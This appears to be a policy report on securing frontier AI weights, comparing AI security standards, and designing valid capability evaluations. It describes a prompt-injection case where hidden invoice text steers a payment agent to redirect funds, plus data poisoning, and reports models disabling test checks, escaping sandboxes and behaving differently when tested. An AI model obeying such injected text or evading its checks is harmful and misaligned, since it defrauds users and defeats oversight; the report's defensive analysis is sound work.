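Suppose tests show a new model can give serious help with cyberattacks, and it falls in Tier 2 of the three tiers that OpenAI's framework has for this risk. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them.

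Criminal groups would gain most, because the model would let a few people do the work of many. An employee might also copy the weights and sell them to such a group. Criminal groups and employees who steal weights both belong to RAND's third class of attacker, so the developer needs at least SL3.

Intelligence agencies already have skilled hackers, but the model would let them run more operations, and its weights would save a rival country the cost of training. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard SL4-type operations a year. With that capacity, they could easily target a frontier developer, so SL4 is the right level for this model.

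SL5 is harder to justify. Even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations, and a Tier 2 model would let them do little that they cannot already do. A Tier 3 model might be worth such an operation, and so might one that could automate AI research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. A developer that expects to train either kind of model within a few years should start planning for SL5 now.

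Moving from SL3 to SL4 would change the company in several ways:

| | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Dedicated, centrally managed devices | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| Weights in use | Restricted software interfaces | Confidential computing and specialised hardware for outside connections |
| Review of activity | Continuous monitoring and alerts | Enforced delays that leave time for review, and logs protected by hardware |
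| Independent layers | Two | Four |
| Security team | Has experience with advanced attackers | Can also find unknown software flaws, and has authority to put security first |
| People | Insider threat programme | Also integrity tests, and vetting of investors |

RAND gives no price or timetable for these changes, but says that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and that developers may have to set up their data centres differently. Building work and new hardware can easily take longer than the few weeks between the end of training and a model's release. A developer that waits for test results before starting this work could have a model that needs SL4 protection in a data centre that only meets SL3. The target level should therefore depend on the capabilities a developer expects when it plans the training run, and a regulator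 can ask for that forecast when it receives the compute estimate.

How much security slows research depends on how many people need direct access to the weights. If a security review adds a day to a two-day experiment, a team that runs its experiments one after another completes a third fewer of them. This would most affect researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need to read the weights themselves, and would have little effect on those who only send the model questions and read its answers. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting direct access to a few dozen people at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces reduce the conflict between security and research speed, since they let more people work with the model without being able to copy it.

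Strict rules can put a developer at a disadvantage against competitors that don't face them. Applying the same level to every developer of comparable models solves this within a country, but not between countries. But a developer that loses its weights to a foreign competitor also loses most of its lead. For the Tier 2 model, a modest delay seems justified to protect against an agency that could otherwise have the model within weeks. The case is weaker for SL5 measures such as confining each weight enclave to one building. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may make training across several sites infeasible, and they have asked for other solutions.

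If the developer cannot reach SL4 in time, it can still reduce the risk by deleting unnecessary copies, limiting access to a small team, keeping the model off remote sites and postponing release to customers. These steps cost little compared with new buildings. They would not protect the company from a state attacker, so the regulator should also set a deadline for the remaining SL4 measures and restrict further training if the developer misses it.

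### Where companies need the state

No company can match the resources of a major intelligence service or vet staff against police and intelligence files as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five grades of vetting as the best private approximation of government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough. They suggest that governments could help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers.

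Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field needs most. Respondents ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states as most important, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Both depend heavily on governments, because a company cannot impose sanctions on a foreign state and may never learn of a planned attack that its own country's intelligence service has detected. Public-private partnerships ranked sixth. They matter because some safeguards cost more than any one company can justify commercially, since most of the benefit of preventing a theft goes to the public.

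Government support can start before anyone attempts SL5. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends action on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, and considers each step worthwhile even without the others. Timing also matters because shielding and separate networks are much cheaper to include in a data centre's plans than to add later. Operators are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

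For most countries, the harder problem is that the developers and their data centres are abroad. A government without a frontier developer cannot vet the staff or guard the buildings. It can require a security level for market access or public contracts, but it then relies on the developer's home state for the help that SL5 requires. Some governments will be uneasy about this reliance, because a state that helps protect the weights also gains influence over them. RAND notes that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that protection is much harder where a country's own intelligence services act against companies on its soil.

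### Openly released weights

RAND excludes open-weight models from its scale because their weights are already public. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in its report on open models that developers can no longer monitor how people use these models. Critics conclude that strict security for closed models is pointless if anyone can download a similar open model.

The strength of this objection depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If an open model matches the Tier 2 model's abilities after nine months, SL4 has delayed their spread by nine months. Software companies could use that time, and the closed model itself, to find and repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. If the lag is only a few weeks, the benefit is hardly worth rebuilding a data centre. The level of protection should therefore fall once an open model has the same dangerous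 abilities, and regulators need to keep measuring the gap.

The EU Code takes this into account, but not very precisely. It exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The Code does not specify which capabilities count. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks and still be better at breaking into computers. Comparing models on each dangerous capability separately would avoid wrongly exempting such a model.

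The security duties end when a developer publishes the weights, which gives every attacker in RAND's table access to them. Requiring SL4 for a model would make little sense if its developer could then publish the weights without any further check. RAND therefore says that whether to release a model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access. A government that sets a security level needs a matching rule for release. If tests show that criminals must not have the weights, the developer should not publish them until that judgement changes.

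### Checking a developer's claims

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has reached the level it claims. Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, and a lack of known thefts proves little, because capable attackers often go undetected for years. RAND says that judging which real systems meet its benchmarks is difficult and even controversial.

The EU Code requires signatories to arrange independent security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate, so each company largely decides whether it needs one. A stricter rule would require an independent review for every model at SL3 or above. Reviewers would need security clearance for the higher levels. They would report the details to the regulator and only a conclusion to the public.

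Reviewers also need agreed methods. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked auditing protocols seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier simulated attacks second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such services, and they disclose that it could profit from these recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Agreed methods are needed despite this financial interest, but a government should not let companies that sell audits write the audit standard alone.

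Hardware may eventually make part of the checking easier. Chips with suitable security features can produce a signed statement of which code they are running, a process called attestation. A regulator could use this to confirm, without seeing the weights, that a weight enclave runs only approved software. Attestation would not reveal a bribed employee or a forgotten copy of the weights on a machine outside the enclave.

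## Choosing security controls for models and the systems built on them

An attacker who cannot steal a model's weights may still be able to control its behaviour, for instance by emailing instructions to an office whose AI system reads incoming messages. Security levels for weights do little to prevent this. Developers and the organisations that use their models also need controls for training data, inputs, components and permissions. Several standards bodies publish catalogues of such controls, which mostly recommend similar measures but differ in how firmly they word them and in whether anyone has to test the result.

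### Weaknesses that ordinary standards miss

Ordinary security standards such as ISO 27001 focus on keeping unauthorised people and programs away from systems and data. They assume that software does what its code specifies and that a program can read a document without following instructions in it. Neither assumption holds for a language model, so five weaknesses remain.

An attacker can poison training data by planting material that trains the model to behave harmfully, such as by approving any document that contains a certain phrase. Developers collect much of their data from public websites, where a poisoned page looks like any other. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) warns that developers will probably discover the poisoning only after training, if at all.

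A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an email, web page or file, and the model may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Filters and special training make it less likely but do not rule it out.

A competitor can also train a copy of a model by asking it many questions and collecting the answers, and an attacker can sometimes use the same method to recover personal data from the training set. Access controls don't stop this because each question looks like normal use.

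Most AI products combine a model with software libraries, data sets and add-ons from other suppliers, and someone may have tampered with any of them. Virus scanners detect malicious code, but harmful behaviour in a model is encoded in its weights, where a scanner cannot recognise it. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, so that customers can confirm they received the same file, but the hash does not show that the original was harmless.

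Finally, agents often have too many permissions. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code, without a person directing each step. If it has more access than its task requires, a mistake or a hidden instruction can do more damage. Ordinary access controls won't detect the problem because the agent is using its own valid account.

### The candidate catalogues

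ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is the most complete catalogue written specifically for AI security. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 as the successor to its specification TS 104 223, and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard. It has 13 principles, arranged in five phases from design to end of life, and 72 provisions, of which 49 contain a requirement ("shall") and 23 contain only recommendations ("should"). Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* also reported 72 provisions in the earlier specification, so an organisation that followed that specification should have little to redo.

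Nearly every principle in the ETSI standard names who is mainly responsible. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it within an organisation, and data custodians control the data. One organisation can have several of these roles. For assessing conformity, the standard refers to a companion document, TS 104 216. ETSI was still developing that document in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reported that guidance on the particular risks of generative AI is also due. The standard is voluntary. Estonia's catalogue entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard does not bring the legal benefits of a harmonised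 standard.

The standard is based on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025). The code is voluntary, and organisations check their own compliance. In a consultation, 80 per cent of respondents supported the plan to issue a code and turn it into a global standard. The code has the same 13 principles as the standard and nearly identical provisions, and the government has promised to update it to match ETSI's text. A British office can treat the two as one document, but should cite ETSI's version in contracts because foreign suppliers are more likely to know it.

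NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, for AI. The SL5 draft also builds on this catalogue, which contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families. US federal agencies must already choose controls from it. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five overlays, or adapted sets of controls, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI (which forecasts or classifies), single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. On 20 October 2026, the project's page listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. NIST (2026) explains that the outline will become part of two later reports. For developers, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests matching the controls to NIST's guidance on secure software and on misuse of models, if resources allow.

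The overlays therefore contain no requirements for agents yet. Once they do, assessors will be able to check those requirements as they check the rest of SP 800-53, by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing controls. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, NIST has also asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, a step towards more detailed guidance.

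A second NIST document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is broader and less detailed. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists 106 security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile proposes three priorities for each outcome, one for securing AI systems, one for using AI in defence and one for resisting attackers who use AI, each on a scale from 1 (highest) to 3. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI, or that may face attackers who use it, and it offers no certification. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and NIST planned a fuller one for 2026.

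ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, exists largely so that companies can obtain certificates. Besides its management requirements, it has an annex of 38 controls. An organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI chooses which controls apply and must justify leaving any out. An outside auditor examines records and interviews staff, then usually issues a certificate for three years, with yearly follow-up visits.

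ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on attacks against AI systems and possible countermeasures. It sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify anyone against it. It was still a draft in 2025, so an official should confirm its current stage before citing it in a contract.

CEN and CENELEC are still drafting their cybersecurity specification, prEN 18282, so its requirements are not final. It is meant to support Article 15 of the AI Act, under which high-risk AI systems must resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Its main users would be the providers of those systems. It does not replace the EU Code of Practice.

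### An agent that reads email and pays invoices

A government office might give an AI agent access to its accounts mailbox and payment system so that it can read invoices, compare them with purchase orders and pay those that match. An attacker could then send an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier but contains instructions in white text on a white background, invisible to a human reader. The instructions are to replace the supplier's bank details with the attacker's and to record the change as checked. If the agent follows them, the office pays the attacker, even though nobody has installed malware or stolen a password.

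| Catalogue | Provisions that bear on the attack | Evidence | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code | Systems must withstand attacks (5.1.2-2; 2.2 in the code) and have only the permissions they need (5.1.2-6; 2.6) | A risk assessment of the permissions, and security tests before deployment | Which attacks to test, and how many may succeed |
| NIST overlays | None for agents yet; SP 800-53 itself has least privilege (AC-6) and input validation (SI-10) | Documents, interviews and tests of each control | Instructions in plain English, which pass checks on format and length |
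| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Least privilege (PR.AA-05) and monitoring of inputs for attacks (DE.CM-09), both priority 1 | None specified | Any binding requirement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessment, and documented measures to verify the system (A.6.2.4) | Records that the organisation followed its own process | Whether that process includes prompt injection at all |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on attacks against AI systems | None, as it only makes recommendations | Anything an auditor could enforce |
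| European draft, prEN 18282 | Resistance to attempts to alter a system's outputs | Depends on the final text | This agent, unless the law classes it as high-risk |

An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, but one that decides who receives welfare benefits would be. The office could still use the European specification voluntarily once it is finished.

ETSI's requirement that systems withstand attacks comes closest to addressing prompt injection, but the standard names it only in the introduction. Its provision on threat modelling, the planned search for ways to attack a system, gives three other examples: data poisoning and two methods of extracting information about training data. An office that considered only those three would miss prompt injection, the attack most likely to cost it money.

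The supplier's filter may not block every hidden instruction, so the office also needs controls that limit the damage when one fools the agent. If the filter fails once in 200 attempts and an attacker sends 500 emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 per cent, assuming each attempt is independent.

The provisions on permissions help most here. The agent needs to read suppliers' registered bank details but not to change them. A separate account that the agent cannot use should release any payment to a new payee or above a modest sum. With these limits, the attack fails even if the agent tries to follow the hidden instruction.

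Human approval works only if the official has information that the attacker could not influence. Where an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires technical measures to support that oversight. An official who approves payments based on the agent's summary may be reading what the attacker told the agent to write. The approval screen should instead show the original invoice beside the bank details from the supplier register.

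Payment limits do not protect the mailbox. A hidden instruction could tell the agent to forward confidential emails, and Megas and colleagues warn that AI can always leak sensitive data it has access to. The office can restrict which addresses the agent may write to, but it has to think of this measure itself, because the catalogues cover it only under the general principle of least privilege.

Detection has a similar gap. ETSI requires system operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs, so an office could meet every requirement and still overlook weeks of fraudulent payments. Megas and colleagues advise giving each AI system its own identity and monitoring its network traffic separately, which makes it easier to tell whether a person or the agent caused an event.

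Once the office discovers the fraud, going back to the previous version may not help, as it usually would with faulty software. Megas and colleagues point out that earlier models may have the same weakness and that a resistant model can be difficult to create. ETSI requires developers to tell system operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, and requires operators to tell their users. A supplier that has sent no such warning about prompt injection has probably not looked for the weakness carefully enough.

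### When a clean audit hides a weak product

A supplier can have a certificate for its management process and still sell an agent that pays fraudsters. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that the supplier assessed its risks, wrote a test plan, followed it and corrected the faults it found. If the plan consisted of 20 well-known injection phrases and the agent resisted them all, the auditor would find nothing wrong. A red team, a group of specialists hired to attack the system, might then reword the instruction as a note from the finance director and obtain a payment in one afternoon. The audit would be accurate but of little use to the office, because nobody had tried an attack the supplier had not prepared for.

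An official can often spot the problem before the red team does. The certificate may name a company or department but no product or version. The audit report may cover missing documents but no attempted attacks. The supplier may be unable to say how many attacks its own testers tried and how many succeeded.

An old certificate is another warning sign, since the model behind an agent may change several times while the certificate is valid. When ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, its specification for continuous, automated conformity assessment, it said that point-in-time audits were no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. Continuous checks will catch changes sooner, but they still need to test the system with attacks.

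This is partly because a requirement is easier to write than a test for it. In two case studies, on AI fairness and AI incident reporting, Agarwal and Nene's *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025) found gaps that included a lack of standard assessment procedures. Similarly, a standard can require an agent to withstand prompt injection, but auditors have no agreed test for it.

The catalogues vary in how much testing they call for. ETSI and the UK code are the strictest. They require a security assessment with tests before a developer releases a system, and further tests before an operator deploys it. They recommend, but do not require, independent testers and retesting after a major update. The Cyber AI Profile mentions red-teaming under an outcome that it assigns priority 3 for securing AI systems. SP 800-53 has a control for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break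 into a system, but NIST's standard selections include it only for systems whose failure would have severe effects. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation choose its tests.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* as voluntary guidance, mainly for developers of the largest models. They treat red-teaming as a minimum expectation and want developers to track important risks, such as data poisoning, even when they cannot yet measure them. This is sensible, because a catalogue limited to what auditors can test today would leave out some of the most serious weaknesses.

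Process certificates are useful because a test covers only one version at one time, and a supplier without an orderly process may fail to fix the flaws it reveals or may introduce new ones in the next update. Ideally, an official should ask for both a certificate and a test report. But for an agent that can spend public money, a good test report is more useful than a certificate. The contract can require testers whom the supplier did not choose to attack the agent as installed, with the office's real permissions and a realistic mailbox.

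### Building on existing standards or writing new ones

Most of the controls that would protect the office's money are old. Banks separated the power to prepare a payment from the power to release it long before they had computers. Megas and colleagues write "standard cybersecurity practices apply" beside many of the outcomes in their draft. The main argument for starting from existing security standards is that agencies and suppliers already have staff, auditors and contract terms for these practices, and a separate AI regime would make them repeat much of the work.

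AI products also run on ordinary operating systems and cloud services, which general standards can cover. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes a standard of 18 November 2026 that sets generic security principles for digital products, from browsers to routers. More than 30 standards are being prepared for the Act, and those for particular product types will add detailed requirements to these principles. AI security could work the same way, with a short AI standard that adds to a general one.

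Supporters of new standards reply that the old ones rest on assumptions that don't hold for language models. An assessor who applies SP 800-53's input validation control to the email agent will check things like permitted characters and acceptable values, which the fraudulent invoice will pass. The assessor could also overlook the few AI-specific measures among a thousand familiar controls, especially if they have never tested a model.

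Adapting existing controls has so far been slower than writing new requirements. The UK code became a European standard in just over ten months, while NIST's overlay project still listed only one outline fourteen months after NIST issued its concept paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, because a general requirement is quick to write. ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks is a single sentence, whereas an overlay is supposed to show an agency how to apply each control.

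The practical choice for most governments is to keep their existing security standard for everything it handles well and add ETSI's EN 304 223 for weaknesses specific to AI. EN 304 223 is finished, free to download and worded so that a buyer can put it in a contract. The buyer should turn three of its recommendations into requirements: independent security testers, regular log analysis, and new security tests after every major update. The contract must also specify which attacks the testers will attempt and how many successful ones the buyer will accept, because the standard specifies neither.

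## Designing a test that measures the right thing

Security standards rarely specify how to test an AI model, so regulators and buyers usually have to choose the tests themselves. Suppose a regulator must decide whether a new model's weights need SL4 protection, which depends on how much the model would help someone attack a computer network. The easiest test to find is a set of multiple-choice questions about computer security. Even if the model answers 90 per cent correctly, the regulator still won't know whether it can help someone break into a network.

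Two voluntary documents describe how to choose a better test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models. It builds on a more detailed American draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST had announced no final version by 5 December, so a contract that cites the document should specify the initial public draft.

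Both documents cover automated benchmark evaluations. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring, and an automated evaluation uses software to do the scoring. NIST acknowledges that these tests cannot serve every purpose but considers them particularly useful for organisations with little time, expertise or money.

### The decision and the construct

Testers should begin with the decision that the result will inform. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises them to ask who will use the result and which findings would change the next step. In the example, the regulator would require SL4 if the model could carry out most of an attack, and SL3 otherwise. If every plausible score would lead to the same decision, the test isn't worth running. A common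 error is to run a familiar benchmark first and look for a use for the score afterwards.

The decision also affects how to count successes. If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts at an attack, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. That model would be very useful to a criminal who can keep trying. But an office assistant that handles 90 per cent of cases correctly has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 cases without a mistake. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the American draft, Princeton researchers say accuracy is a necessary but insufficient objective, and want NIST to add reliability as another.

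Next, testers define the construct, the capability they want to measure. "Cyber capability" is too vague, because testers could claim that almost any security test measures it. A more useful construct would be the ability to start from an ordinary employee's account and, without human help, take control of the main server on a small company network with common commercial defences. This definition leaves out some skills, such as tricking employees into revealing passwords, and the testers should say so.

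The Network also advises measuring the parts of a construct separately. For a network attack, these include finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, moving from one computer to the next and avoiding detection. A model that fails only at avoiding detection might need very little human help, but a single overall score would not show this.

### From quiz questions to a network break-in

The security quiz may have high construct validity as a test of textbook knowledge, but low construct validity as a test of breaking into networks. To draw conclusions about attacks from quiz scores, the regulator would need evidence on several points:

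| What the quiz leaves open | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether the model can use what it knows | Success at the same techniques on real software |
| Whether it can combine single steps into an attack | Complete exercises in which it must find the flaws itself |
| Whether it can succeed against active defences | Exercises with working alarms and people who respond to them |
| Whether it worked out the answers or remembered them | Similar scores on new, unpublished questions |
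| Whether the score is high enough to matter | Results of skilled people on the same tasks |
| Whether the quiz measures security skill in particular | Quiz scores that predict exercise results better than unrelated tests do |

Testers will often find it easier to replace the quiz with something closer to an attack than to collect all this evidence. When the British and American institutes assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they used a benchmark called ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that testers give the model a vulnerability and measure whether it can develop a complete exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. This requires practical skill, but it doesn't test whether the model can find the flaw or do most of what an attacker does after getting in. A high score would justify a full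 network exercise, and the regulator would still need its result to choose between SL3 and SL4.

The last row of the table is the hardest to satisfy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from psychological testing. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together from model to model (convergent validity), and they should do so more closely than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). In the simplest mathematical version, each score depends on an ability that nobody can observe directly:

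score = weight × ability + error

If testers put all scores and the ability on a common scale, and the errors are unrelated, the expected correlation between two tests of one ability is the product of their weights. A quiz with a weight of 0.8 and a network exercise with a weight of 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. But the correlation does not identify which ability the tests share. More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so the quiz and the exercise could correlate only because both depend on general ability. A regulator can check this by testing whether scores on a history quiz predict the exercise results as well as the security quiz does. If they do, the security quiz provides no specific information about hacking.

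### What the 2025 review found

Few published benchmarks come with this much evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The search began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the final 445 and reviewed them in detail.

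| Finding | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

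Even when articles offered a definition, the reviewers considered it contested in 47.8 per cent of cases. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different researchers. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area.

These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers the public benchmarks that a new evaluator is likely to start with, but it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it does not show how good the developers' own tests are. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist, and the Network adopted several of the checklist's items almost word for word.

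### Selecting a benchmark

The Network expects most evaluators to use existing benchmarks and advises them to survey what is available. Evaluation software such as the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot comes with many benchmarks installed, and evaluators can easily make the mistake of choosing one just because it is there. They should record what each candidate is said to measure, read some of its questions and decide whether it does measure that.

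Convenient material can mislead in ways that only such a reading reveals. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a security quiz written for a professional certificate may cover company policy in detail but barely mention how attackers work.

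The benchmark must also be suitably difficult. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. If three models score 97, 98 and 98 per cent on the quiz, the regulator can't tell which would help an attacker most, and the remaining errors may come from faulty questions. A benchmark that no model can do is equally unhelpful. Benchmarks can become obsolete quickly, so evaluators should look up recent scores before choosing one.

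Another problem is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions, their answers or something very similar. The model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out. According to Bean and colleagues, this is likely to happen even when developers act in good faith. They cite GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had seen some of the originals. Contamination makes models look more capable than they are, so a regulator may demand too much protection and a buyer may choose a poor product.

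Evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on those with scores on the public ones. They can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in the benchmark's files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. NIST is trying a more centralised solution, the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which will grade models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The programme will start with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders cannot check whether secret questions are any good.

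Some risks require new benchmarks. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government involvement does not make a benchmark valid, so an agency that adopts DualChem should examine it as carefully as any other.

### Identical conditions or the best conditions

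The evaluation protocol sets out the tasks, the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring. The Network considers it good practice to approve the protocol before testers start work on the model, which makes it harder to adjust the method to get a preferred result.

The main choice is whether to test every model under identical conditions or under the conditions that suit it best. Suppose model A completes 40 per cent of the tasks and model B 55 per cent when both are given identical prompts. After the testers spend a week adapting the prompts to each model, A completes 65 per cent and B 60 per cent. Both comparisons can be correct. An office that plans to give its staff one standard prompt should buy B. A regulator should give more weight to the results with adapted prompts, because a serious attacker would also spend time finding out what works.

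The Network resolves this by separating grading from generation, which is how the model produces its answers. The same graders must apply the same criteria to every model, because otherwise a difference in scores might only reflect a difference in strictness. Testers may also standardise prompts and settings, depending on what they want to learn.

Using identical prompts can make a comparison unfair, because prompts that testers developed on one company's model may work less well on others. Adapting the prompts to each model can also introduce bias, since testers may work harder on a model they know well. Testers can limit these problems by spending the same number of staff hours and the same computing budget on each model, and by publishing results for both identical and adapted prompts. Running both tests costs more, so a small evaluator may have to choose the one that better suits the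 decision the results will inform.

The protocol should also resemble real use as closely as the budget allows. For the regulator, this means giving the model the tools an attacker would have, such as a command line and common hacking software.

### Eliciting the capability

Capability elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation, is itself an experiment. Testers change one thing, such as the prompt or how much the model is allowed to reason, then record how the score changes. If they stop too early, they may report that a model cannot do something it could do with clearer instructions.

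Several settings can have a large effect on a model's test results. Letting the model reason for longer usually improves its score but costs more to run. The company that runs the model may use a compressed version or limit how much text it can process, so two companies can offer the same model with different capabilities. Safeguards also affect the score, because a refusal looks the same as a failure. When the concern is theft of the model, testers should try to switch the safeguards off, because a thief would do the same.

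Too much adjustment causes the opposite error, making the model look more capable than it is. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with each prompt. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 63 per cent on average, by luck. Reporting that figure would overstate the model's ability by 13 percentage points. The Network calls using the same data to choose a prompt and to measure the model's success rate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

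To avoid it, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. With 100 tasks, testers might use 4 to see how the model behaves, 72 to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 24 only once, for the final score. As a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent of tasks go to adjustment and 20 to 30 per cent to the final test, but with thousands of tasks the share for adjustment can be much smaller. In the example, 24 tasks give only a rough estimate, so the regulator might need a larger benchmark.

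### Grading the answers

Some tasks are easy to grade. In a network exercise, testers can hide a file on the main server and use a simple program to check whether the model has retrieved it. Open-ended answers, such as a written plan of attack, need a person or a language model to judge them against a rubric, a list of criteria for each grade. In the 2025 review, 81.3 per cent of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a correct answer, 17.1 per cent on language models as judges and 13.0 per cent on human ratings.

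Automatic grading makes large tests practical, but it can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score. Quizzes are common partly because they are easier to grade than attacks. The Network therefore wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, and to compare the automatic grader with human judgements on a representative sample.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose experts grade 200 plans and find that 20 would work. A faulty grader that rejects every plan agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time, yet it has missed every dangerous plan. Evaluators can correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

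kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.9, so kappa is zero and the grader is no better than chance. Evaluators should also count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, since a regulator may consider one error much worse than the other. If the experts often disagree with each other, evaluators should revise the rubric before automating the grading.

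### Debugging the evaluation

Before the full run, testers should try the evaluation on a few tasks and read the transcripts, which record what the model received and did. Looking only at the average score is a common error. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, but the transcripts show that 10 of the passes came from a solution file the testers left on the computer by mistake, and that 15 of the failures were refusals. The model has properly completed 40 tasks and attempted and failed 35. Its true success rate could be between 40 and 65 per cent, and the testers need to fix and rerun the other 25 tasks to find out.

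Models also look up answers online or disable the checks that would have failed them. Testers can block internet access and isolate the test computers. They can also use another model to search the transcripts for cheating, provided they check its findings against human judgements. But isolation can fail. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

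An unexpectedly low score may come from a fault in how testers are running the model. They can detect this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. They should explain any large difference before they continue, though it does not prove that either side is wrong.

### When a model recognises the test

Some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in real use. Testers can sometimes see this recognition in the transcript, when a model writes that the situation looks artificial. The Network recommends reporting such remarks and discussing what they mean for the result. A model may also notice the test without saying so, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure this.

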